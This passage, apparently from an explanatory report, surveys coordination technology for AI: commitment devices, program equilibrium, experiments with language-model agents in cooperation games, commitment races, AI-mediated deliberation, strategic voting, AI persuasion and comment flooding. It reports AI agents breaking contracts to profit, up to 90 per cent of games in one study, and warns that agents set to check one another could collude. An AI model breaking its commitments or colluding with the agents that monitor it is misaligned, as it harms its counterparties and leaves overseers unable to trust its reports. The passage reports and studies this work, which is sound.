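Several of these tools address transaction costs directly. The facilitation tool would handle groups of 3 to 300 people and revise its proposal as they objected. Confidential monitoring could do more, because it would let parties prove what they can now only claim. A developer could show a rival that it had kept to a limit without handing over its research. Confidential monitoring is also one of the hardest tools to build, since both sides would have to trust the auditor and the hardware it runs on. Whether such tools can make deals between agents binding is a separate question.

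Forethought warns in *Defense-favoured coordination tech* that some ways of advancing these tools would do harm. People could use them, especially the confidential ones, to fix prices, run crime rings or plan coups. Cartels, criminals and coup plotters also have collective action problems, and the rest of society benefits when they fail to solve them. An officer who would join a coup only if fifty others did may never find out whether they would, because asking the wrong person means prison. A matching tool that kept every name secret until fifty people had signed up would remove that risk.

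Jurcys and Fenwick see a similar danger in copyright markets, where agents acting for different owners might collude. They want human institutions to supervise the agents, with rules before a deal and checks after it. Forethought still expects speeding up the development of some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because they could help the rest of society coordinate against abuse.

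It may be hard to build a tool that helps with good agreements while blocking bad ones. An agreement among AI companies to slow down is an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, which is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. A negotiation system designed to refuse secret deals between competitors might refuse this agreement too, unless a government had approved it beforehand.

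## Making promises binding

Once negotiators have agreed on a deal, the parties still have to carry it out. Often one of them has to act first, and the other can then keep the benefit and break its promise. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of a customer who pays a contractor for a house that won't be ready for over a year. If the customer can't hold the contractor to the deal, the customer may do better not to pay, and then nobody builds the house. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

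Suppose developers A and B face the earlier prisoner's dilemma and agree to slow down, but A has to go first. Once A does, B gets 5 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word, so B races. A can foresee this, so it never slows down, and both get 1. B gets 1 instead of 3 because it can't make a promise that A has reason to believe. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 listed this inability to commit among the reasons rational states go to war.

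### What a penalty changes

A commitment device is anything that makes it costly or impossible for an actor to go back on its word. A fine is a simple one. Without it, the payoffs are:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both developers accept a penalty of 3 for racing, they become:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
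| A races | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Each developer now does better by slowing down, whatever the other does, so A can safely slow down first. Since neither races, neither pays the fine.

Racing earns a developer 2 points more than pacing if its rival paces, and 1 point more if its rival races. With a fine below 1, racing is still the better choice in both cases. With a fine above 2, pacing is better in both. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game into chicken, where a developer does better to race if its rival paces and to pace if its rival races. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be above 4 to make pacing the better choice in both cases.

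The device also has to bind both developers or neither. If only A accepts the penalty, B races and A gets 0, which is worse than no deal. If the penalty takes effect only once both have signed, A loses nothing by signing first.

### Contracts and mediators

A contract can direct the fine to the injured party. Suppose a developer that races while its rival paces must pay that rival 3. The racer ends up with 2 and the pacer with 3, and when both race the payments cancel out. Pacing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and a developer that keeps its word no longer loses if its rival cheats.

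This works only if someone can collect the payment. If winning the race were worth 50 instead of 5, the payment would have to exceed 47, and a company might not have that much or might have become too powerful for a court to make it pay. When the promise is between states, no court can force them to pay.

A mediator can work without fines or payments. This kind of mediator makes the decision for every player that delegates to it, following a rule it has published in advance. Suppose the rule is to pace if both developers delegate and to race on behalf of a developer that delegates alone. The table shows A's payoffs.

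| A's choice | B delegates | B races | B paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Race | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pace | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse for A than either of the other choices, and it is better than both if B delegates too. A doesn't have to trust B, but it must trust the mediator and give up control permanently. If a developer could take back its computers after its rival had slowed down, the hold-up problem would return. For a real slowdown, the mediator would probably have to control both developers' data centres.

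### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players can also bind themselves through software. Each player submits a program, a computer runs both, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The simplest one that sustains cooperation compares the two texts:

```
if other_program == my_program:
    pace
else:
    race
```

If both developers submit this program, the texts match, both pace and each gets 3. A developer that submits anything else faces an opponent that races, and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so submitting the program is an equilibrium in a single-round game where ordinary players would both race. The idea predates Tennenholtz's paper; *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

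Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. These outcomes include a lopsided one in which A always paces and B races half the time, so that A gets 1.5 and B gets 4. Both racing is still an equilibrium.

#### Why the simplest program is fragile

The program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to the other program's code, such as an added comment, makes it defect. Two companies that implemented the same rule independently would almost certainly write different code, so both would race.

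Later programs look at what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. The main example in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is one of these programs. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program.

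When two such programs meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent circularity. It states that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, developed this approach, and the 2016 paper extended it to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

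Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler fix. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 10 per cent, without simulating the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. If both players use this program, the simulated program may start a simulation of its own, and so on, but each program has a 10 per cent chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain is ten programs long on average, and once it ends, every program in it cooperates. Against an opponent that always races, the program still cooperates one time in ten and is exploited.

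Simulation also works on programs too complicated to prove anything about, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes, so it suits today's AI models better. But with more players, the number of simulations can grow without end. If each program has to simulate two others, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average.

All these programs need access to the other side's code and some assurance that this code will make the decision. A company could show its rival one model and use another. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs with only partial information about each other, such as answers to test questions or the fact that two agents come from the same company. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased how much cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium and how much emerged as successful programs spread. They see this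 partly as a danger, since developers sometimes rely on AI agents to check one another, and cooperation between those agents would be collusion.

### Tests with AI agents

These devices all work in theory. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can use some of them. They had six AI agents play four games and told each agent to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return, and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning turned on and one without.

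In the contract and mediator versions, every agent proposed a contract or a mediator's rule, and the agents voted on the proposals. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. In other versions, the agents played repeatedly with the same partner, or met new partners whose past behaviour they could see. Each combination of agents played each game three times under each mechanism, and each agent made more than 8,000 decisions.

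The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the agents that scored best, which they could not do for reputation.

| Mechanism | All six agents equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
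| Reputation, with the histories of past partners too | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's history only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 99.9% |

Without any mechanism, every agent except the one running on the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Switching made this worse by driving out the GPT-4o agent, which sometimes cooperated. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, the agents that cooperated badly scored worst, so switching removed them instead. The last column therefore shows which agents would survive competition and is not evidence that any of them learned to cooperate.

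With the mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored 85 to 87 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 76, Qwen 58 and GPT-4o only 24. Qwen and GPT-4o did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an option was best but chose at random to stay unpredictable. The weaker agents accepted contracts more readily, which helps explain why contracts did better when all six agents were equally common.

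Contract payments can leave one side with more than it would get from plain cooperation. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114 per cent while Claude scored 56 per cent, partly because Claude was sometimes too generous.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. But the fuller version of reputation reached 23 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for contracts. Agents may not find a good equilibrium even when one exists. The vote probably helped them find one, since it settled which proposal everyone would use and one good proposal was often enough.

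#### Contracts that the agents write themselves

Wyse and colleagues studied contracts in more detail with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, try to cross a 16-square board from one corner to the opposite corner. To enter a red or blue square, a player must give up a chip of that colour, but Red starts with no blue chips and Blue with no red ones. A player scores 20 points for reaching the opposite corner plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't get there. If both take the shortest route, they score 140 points in total.

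Either player can promise to pay for the other's future steps but can later break that promise. The six models, each playing against a copy of itself, broke 32 per cent of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, an AI judge turned the deal into a list of squares, and the game's software transferred the chips automatically. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge decided at each step whether it applied. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal this often:

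| Agreement | Both players finish |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract as a list of squares | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the others, roughly 1.3 per player, so players still had to trade for the rest. But players with an ordinary-language contract proposed half as many further deals, often because they thought the contract was enough. An incomplete binding contract can therefore be worse than none if the parties stop negotiating.

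Across all boards, the list contract raised the average joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. But on boards where Red could finish alone and Blue needed help, Blue's score rose by 68 per cent while Red's didn't change significantly. In treaty terms, Red had a good outside option and received nothing extra for signing. A third type of contract, which let players promise each other points for reaching the goal, often produced very unequal deals on these boards. In 39 per cent of cases, only one side was promised anything.

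Five of the six models played each board only once under each type of contract, and all of them are weaker than the best current models. LLaMA Maverick reached 97 per cent of the maximum without any contract, so a contract could improve its result only slightly.

#### When nobody enforces the contract

In both studies, software enforced the contracts perfectly and for free. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removed that enforcement and used newer models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model played the customer or the supplier in an 11-week catering contract, against a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it. The instructions were simply to maximise profit or value.

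The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. It typically withheld the final payment once the supplier had delivered everything, an example of the hold-up problem, and ended up about 6 per cent better off than a customer that complied. Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to keep, so difficulty doesn't explain them.

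When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of breach fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. The models also earned less, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to omit these instructions. More capable agents can evidently write contracts, but agreeing to a contract doesn't ensure that they keep it.

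For AI developers, these experiments support only the limited conclusion that binding terms can help agents that would otherwise cheat, if somebody can enforce them. The games had two or three players, a known set of moves, and payoffs that the software could change at will. Nobody can change the payoffs of a company or a state this way, and checking what a rival has done is much harder than checking a move in a game.

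### The race to commit first

An actor that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a demand. Suppose two AI delegates have to divide 100. Each can stay flexible or commit to taking 80, and if both commit, they fight and each loses 100.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A commits to 80 | 80, 20 | −100, −100 |

If A commits first and B finds out, B does best to accept 20. Each delegate therefore has an incentive to commit first, perhaps before it has fully analyzed the situation. If neither can see the other's choice in time, the game is chicken. In one equilibrium, each commits with probability one fifth, so they fight one time in 25.

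In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warned that agents could rush into disastrous commitments in this way. His argument applies to agents that consider only the consequences of their options and ignore whether someone imposed those options by bullying them. Others benefit from committing against such an agent because it will give in. An agent known to reject unfair demands gives others less reason to make them. But two agents that reject unfair demands can still end up fighting if they disagree about what is fair.

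DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* sets out a more general model with two phases. In the first, two agents, Alice and Bob, can prepare further, commit to some limits on how they will bargain, or open and close channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. This phase ends when each knows which bargaining program the other has committed to. In the second, the programs set the demands and what each agent will do if bargaining fails. If Alice insists on 50 per cent and Bob on 70, bargaining fails and each turns to its outside option, which may be war.

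The programs can be conditional, like those in program equilibrium. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise refuse anything below half. Bob then gains nothing by rushing to commit to demanding 70 per cent, provided he knows in time what Alice's program will do, but if he commits before he knows, they fight.

Alice might even close her channel on purpose. If she can't yet commit to the program she wants, she may worry that Bob will commit to a high demand first. Closing the channel prevents her from hearing about his demand, which removes his reason for making it. But Bob can do the same, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done.

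DiGiovanni's model is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how often bargaining would fail. It assumes that all commitments are fully believable and neither agent has private information, both of which should make agreement easier. It also leaves out reputation and the human developers' choices. Unlike most of the models covered so far, it doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. That seems right for this problem, because an equilibrium requires each agent to correctly anticipate the other's commitment.

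#### Several fair deals

Even patient, highly skilled negotiators may fail to agree on which deal is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares the problem to two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Better reasoning won't settle their disagreement, because neither choice is a mistake.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, can divide a gain by one of two rules. The first gives A 6 and B 2, and the second gives each of them 3. If A's developer trained it to insist on the largest total and B's developer trained it to insist on equality, they reject each other's offers and both get nothing. Both principles are reasonable, and each system may have good reason not to compromise, since a negotiator that always gives way is easy to exploit.

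The two sides could toss a coin to choose between their rules, but they would first have to agree to that, and one side might prefer a coin weighted towards its own rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that every method of settling the dispute favours one side, so the two sides face the same problem when they choose a method. It accepts that many advanced systems might reason their way to a shared principle, but sees no guarantee that developers will train them to do so.

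People from different societies also differ over what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The average offer among Western university students is usually 42 to 48 per cent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the average ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. AI systems from different developers could differ similarly, though systems trained on much the same text by much the same methods might be more alike than those societies.

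### Ways to avoid a clash

An agent can discourage harsh demands without always refusing them. In the game with 100 to divide, suppose B accepts an offer of 20 slightly less than five times out of six and otherwise fights. Committing to 80 is then worth slightly less than 50 to A on average, so A does better by staying flexible. This works only if B does fight when its policy calls for it, and A knows beforehand that it will.

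Another option is a cooling-off period, during which each agent announces its commitment but can still withdraw it after seeing the other's. This would prevent clashes that happen only because neither agent knew what the other was committing to. It would work only if neither agent could bind itself in some other way, and the two might still compete to be the last to back down.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks developers should deal with the problem before their systems start to bargain. Developers don't yet know which notion of fairness would favour them, so they have less to argue about, and they can already see that a conflict would hurt everyone. They could agree on compatible training methods or build one joint system. Both options require rivals to recognise the danger early and to share control or information, and either agreement could fail because the rivals disagree about who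 gains more. Coordination would be easiest if one developer were clearly ahead, because the others could adopt its approach. In a close race, each might commit to an approach before seeing what the others chose.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, avoids the question of fairness. It proposes research into changes to how agents bargain that would leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two agents could agree to bargain exactly as before but to accept the result of a simulated war, instead of fighting a real one, if bargaining fails.

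In the game above, each delegate expects a payoff of 44 when a fight costs each of them 100. If a simulated fight costs them nothing and they still commit to 80 one time in five, each expects 48. But a harmless fight makes commitment more tempting. If the delegates adjust, each commits three times in five and expects 32, which is less than when the fights were real. The delegates therefore have to bind themselves to bargain as though a real fight were still possible, as well as to accept the simulated result if they lose.

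## Deliberation, voting and central decision

Contracts bind only those who sign them, and a deal that needs every signature gives each party a veto. A group can avoid the veto by voting or by leaving the decision to an authority, and discussion beforehand may bring its members closer to agreement. AI can draft compromises, work out how best to vote and argue a case at very little cost. It can also help an authority run everything centrally.

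### Discussion with an AI mediator

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground in a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with people in the UK on social and political questions. It works by simulating an election:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion.
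2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings. A draft that would beat every other draft head to head always wins.
5. Participants rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticism, and the group votes again.

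The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were less divided after using the AI, but not after discussion without a mediator. The AI had only a modest lead in preference. Its advantage in speed was clearer, since it took seconds and people needed several minutes.

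The groups had at most five members. For larger groups, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests working in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then across the whole town. Residents could check the statements at every level. But layers can magnify a minority's influence. If each stage simply followed a majority of six out of ten, 216 of the thousand residents (6 × 6 × 6) could determine the result. The machine is designed to include dissenting views, which should make such an extreme result less likely, but nobody has shown that it works at this scale.

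Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. A group can also agree on a statement too vague to settle anything.

#### Later trials

Two later experiments put an AI facilitator into live discussions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 281 groups each chose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts scattered among the members. AI facilitation led groups to share more of those facts, but neither AI nor human facilitation significantly affected which city they chose.

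Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three divide real money among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. But they did change where the money went. One women's charity received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with one type of facilitator than with none. The transcripts suggest this happened because facilitators repeated unusual proposals when they summarised the discussion, which gave those proposals more weight.

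Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although speaking turns were no more evenly shared than without one. Their approval is therefore poor evidence that the process was fair.

An AI that only helps people word their messages could also shift a group's opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this effect. In a simple version, each person's final opinion is half their original view and half the average of what they hear, and the AI shifts every message 2 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale. The group's average then moves by 2 points. If people give 80 per cent of the weight to what they hear, the average moves by 8 points, because people pass on views the AI has already shifted.

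#### When delegates do the discussing

On the website Habermolt, AI agents deliberate while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user, joins debates on the user's behalf, proposes group statements and ranks those proposed by other agents. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions the agents wrote unprompted were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same phrase. The agents may have filled gaps in what they knew with the underlying model's views.

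Shared errors make the average judgment of many delegates less accurate than their number suggests. Suppose a thousand delegates each misjudge their users slightly, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1. Their average judgment is then only about as accurate as that of ten delegates with independent errors.

Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The winning statements scored between 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Low and colleagues found that more specific statements tended to lose the agents' support.

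### Votes and useful lies

The Habermas Machine relies on people giving their honest opinions. Someone who wants a strict rule might write an extreme opinion to pull the draft towards it. Elections have the same weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that always picks one winner without using chance, where any of at least three options can win and no single voter always gets their way. Under any such rule, some voter in some situation does better by misreporting their preferences.

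Suppose five developers vote on four options for regulating new models: outside tests, a waiting period, a cap on computing power, or no rule. Two of them rank the options in that order, and the other three swap tests and the waiting period. Under the Borda rule, each ballot's first choice gets 3 points, its second 2, its third 1 and its last none.

| Ballots | Tests | Waiting period | Cap | No rule | Winner |
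|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 12 | 13 | 5 | 0 | Waiting period |
| One supporter of tests lies | 12 | 11 | 6 | 1 | Tests |
| All five lie | 6 | 9 | 10 | 5 | Cap |

The liar in the second row moves the waiting period from second place to last, so the waiting period loses 2 points and tests win. In the third row, all five developers use the same trick against their main rival, and the cap wins although each of them actually ranks it third. This is not an equilibrium, because a supporter of the waiting period could make it win by moving the cap to last place. But that developer would have to predict how the other four were going to lie.

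#### Lies that are hard to find

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed a way around the theorem. A useful lie may exist, but if finding it takes too much computation, voters have little choice but to be honest. The single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest option each round and passes its votes on, seemed to offer this protection because finding a useful lie under it is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case as the number of options grows.

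Walsh (2010) warned in *Where are the hard manipulation problems?* that a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most others. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites his experiments with the single transferable vote, in which false ballots that helped the voter were easy to find in practice. Computational hardness also gives no protection against manipulation when there are few options, since a voter can try every ballot. Four options allow only 24 rankings, and ten allow about 3.6 million, which a computer can check easily.

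Cheap computation therefore weakens a barrier that was already low. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defended the barrier partly by arguing that software agents lack both human intuition and the power to solve NP-hard problems. That describes today's AI delegates less well, because they can write and run a search program themselves. They still can't solve every hard case quickly, but their users only need them to solve typical cases.

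Uncertainty about how others will vote may now protect against strategic voting better than the difficulty of calculating a strategic vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda rule fairly easily but had more trouble with instant-runoff voting, the single-winner version of the single transferable vote. AI could weaken the protection from uncertainty too, by predicting people's ballots from their public statements. It is still unclear how well language models can find insincere votes that would help a voter. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test with 600 small elections but haven't reported any model's results.

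Groups can sometimes choose a question on which nobody gains by lying. Suppose the five developers only have to decide how long a pause should last, and each prefers lengths closer to its own ideal. They name 0, 2, 3, 6 and 12 months, and the rule picks the middle answer, 3. The developer that wants 6 months gains nothing by saying 12, because the middle answer stays at 3, and naming anything below 3 would make the pause shorter. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that voters might rank the options in any order. It also doesn't cover rules that use chance. If the developers drew one ballot at random and followed it, each would do best by voting honestly, but an important decision would depend on a lottery.

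### Persuading people

A voter can also get a better result by changing how others want to vote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI does this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint they have since extended. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted in text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how much further agreement moved after these chats than after a chat about something else.

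| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and had time to prepare, and they could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a chat with a canvasser.

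The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and most people couldn't tell them apart.

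The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them. Participants were paid to chat, and did so for a median of about 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without pay.

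Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so the results don't show what happens when both sides have powerful AI. Their effects might cancel out, but neither side could then stop without giving the other an advantage, and both would have a reason to make more claims instead of better ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave power with the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions it will argue for.

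### Overloading the process

AI can also disrupt a decision by using up the decision-makers' attention, even if it changes no one's mind. An official who spends five minutes on each of 20,000 comments needs about 1,670 hours to read them all, which is most of a working year. The official may then miss serious objections.

Mass comments are older than today's AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received nearly 23 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that at least 18 million were not authentic, according to a George Washington University workshop summary. Only about 6 per cent of the comments were unique, according to *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for ACUS, a US government advisory agency. Officials can group identical comments and read one of each, but AI can now word every comment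 differently.

Southern California's air quality authority rejected a plan in 2025 to phase out gas-powered appliances after an AI-powered platform generated more than 20,000 comments against it. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) suggests that the messages may have swayed the board, though nobody knows how it would have voted without them. If they did, the effect would combine overload and persuasion, because board members may have taken the volume as a sign of public opinion.

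Several British regulators have reported a marked rise in long, sophisticated AI-written submissions, according to Etherington's *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* (2026). People on both sides of complaints send them, so the regulator's work grows even if neither side gains an advantage. But the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* found very few AI-written comments in two recent FCC proceedings, though one of them had just 61 comments and the institute relied on an AI detector.

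Agencies can also use AI to sort comments and pick out the distinct arguments. This counters overload if officials weigh reasons rather than count letters. To find out how many people hold a view, they need to check that each sender is a real person, or run a poll. Some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-written comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). But screening by style would also exclude people who used AI to express their own views.

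### Leaving the decision to an authority

A central authority can decide without waiting for agreement and punish those who disobey, which is why some people want one for the most dangerous technologies. But to punish the right people, it has to know who broke the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom worked out how much it has to know.

In her example, two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both respect a grazing limit and nothing if both break it. If only one breaks it, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. An authority that fines every violator 2, and nobody else, solves the problem. But if it judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, a herder whose neighbour respects the limit earns an average of 9.4 after fines by respecting it and 9.6 by breaking it, so both break it. The fine works only if the authority is right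 more than 75 per cent of the time. If AI raised its accuracy to 90 per cent, respecting the limit would earn 9.8 and breaking it 9.2.

#### Why AI may favour the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI removes that obstacle. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a chain of cafés. The headquarters and the managers each make an effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and then divide the earnings according to how much each adds.

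Two numbers largely decide who should own the cafés. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. A manager who owns the café could still get a fraction α of the uncoordinated return without headquarters. With two managers, the rule for dividing earnings gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager adds alongside headquarters and 1/2 to what the manager could do alone. Central ownership multiplies the first part by λ but removes the second, so it gives managers a stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

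λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6.

All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, Hayek is right, and the model always favours local ownership. AI helps the centre by turning know-how into data that can travel, such as sales records and transcripts. It also lets headquarters process more of that data. If there are *N* managers and headquarters can handle only *K* of their cafés, central ownership is better when

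λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, the coordination gain has to exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.5 if it can handle five, and about 1.2 if it can handle all ten.

Businesses were moving toward central decisions before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to bake. Single-shop retailers' share of US retail sales fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These examples show that information technology can help central decision-makers, but other factors also helped large chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions will remain better where signals travel too slowly or cases are too unusual for the data, though they expect these exceptions to shrink.

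The model assumes that managers can't work together without headquarters, which matters a great deal when everyone has strong AI. By the paper's count, ten managers would need 90 links to deal with one another directly and only 10 to deal with a centre. Needing fewer links is a big advantage when people negotiate, but AI delegates would gain little from it. If the managers' delegates could coordinate the cafés themselves, the managers could get much of λ without giving up ownership. The model also describes a firm whose members choose together who owns what, whereas rival states have no headquarters to begin with.

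#### Many overlapping authorities

Ostrom doubted that the only choice was between a central authority and none. She studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some of them for centuries. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved one spot along each day. A crew that took the wrong spot met the crew whose turn it was, so catching cheats took almost no effort.

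The arrangements that lasted tended to share eight features:

- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that respects the users' right to organise
- for large systems, several layers of organisation, each handling what it knows best

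AI could make several of these easier, especially monitoring and settling disputes. Ostrom also argued that many overlapping authorities can try different rules and learn from one another, and that one authority's mistake need not ruin the rest.

That last advantage depends on the damage staying local. Suppose each of ten authorities has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. If a failure harms only the authority's own area, the other nine areas usually escape harm. If one failure harms everyone, as with an escaped pathogen, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent, against 5 per cent for a single, equally careful authority. Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people sharing a resource within one country. Her first feature is hard to reproduce for AI models that anyone can download.

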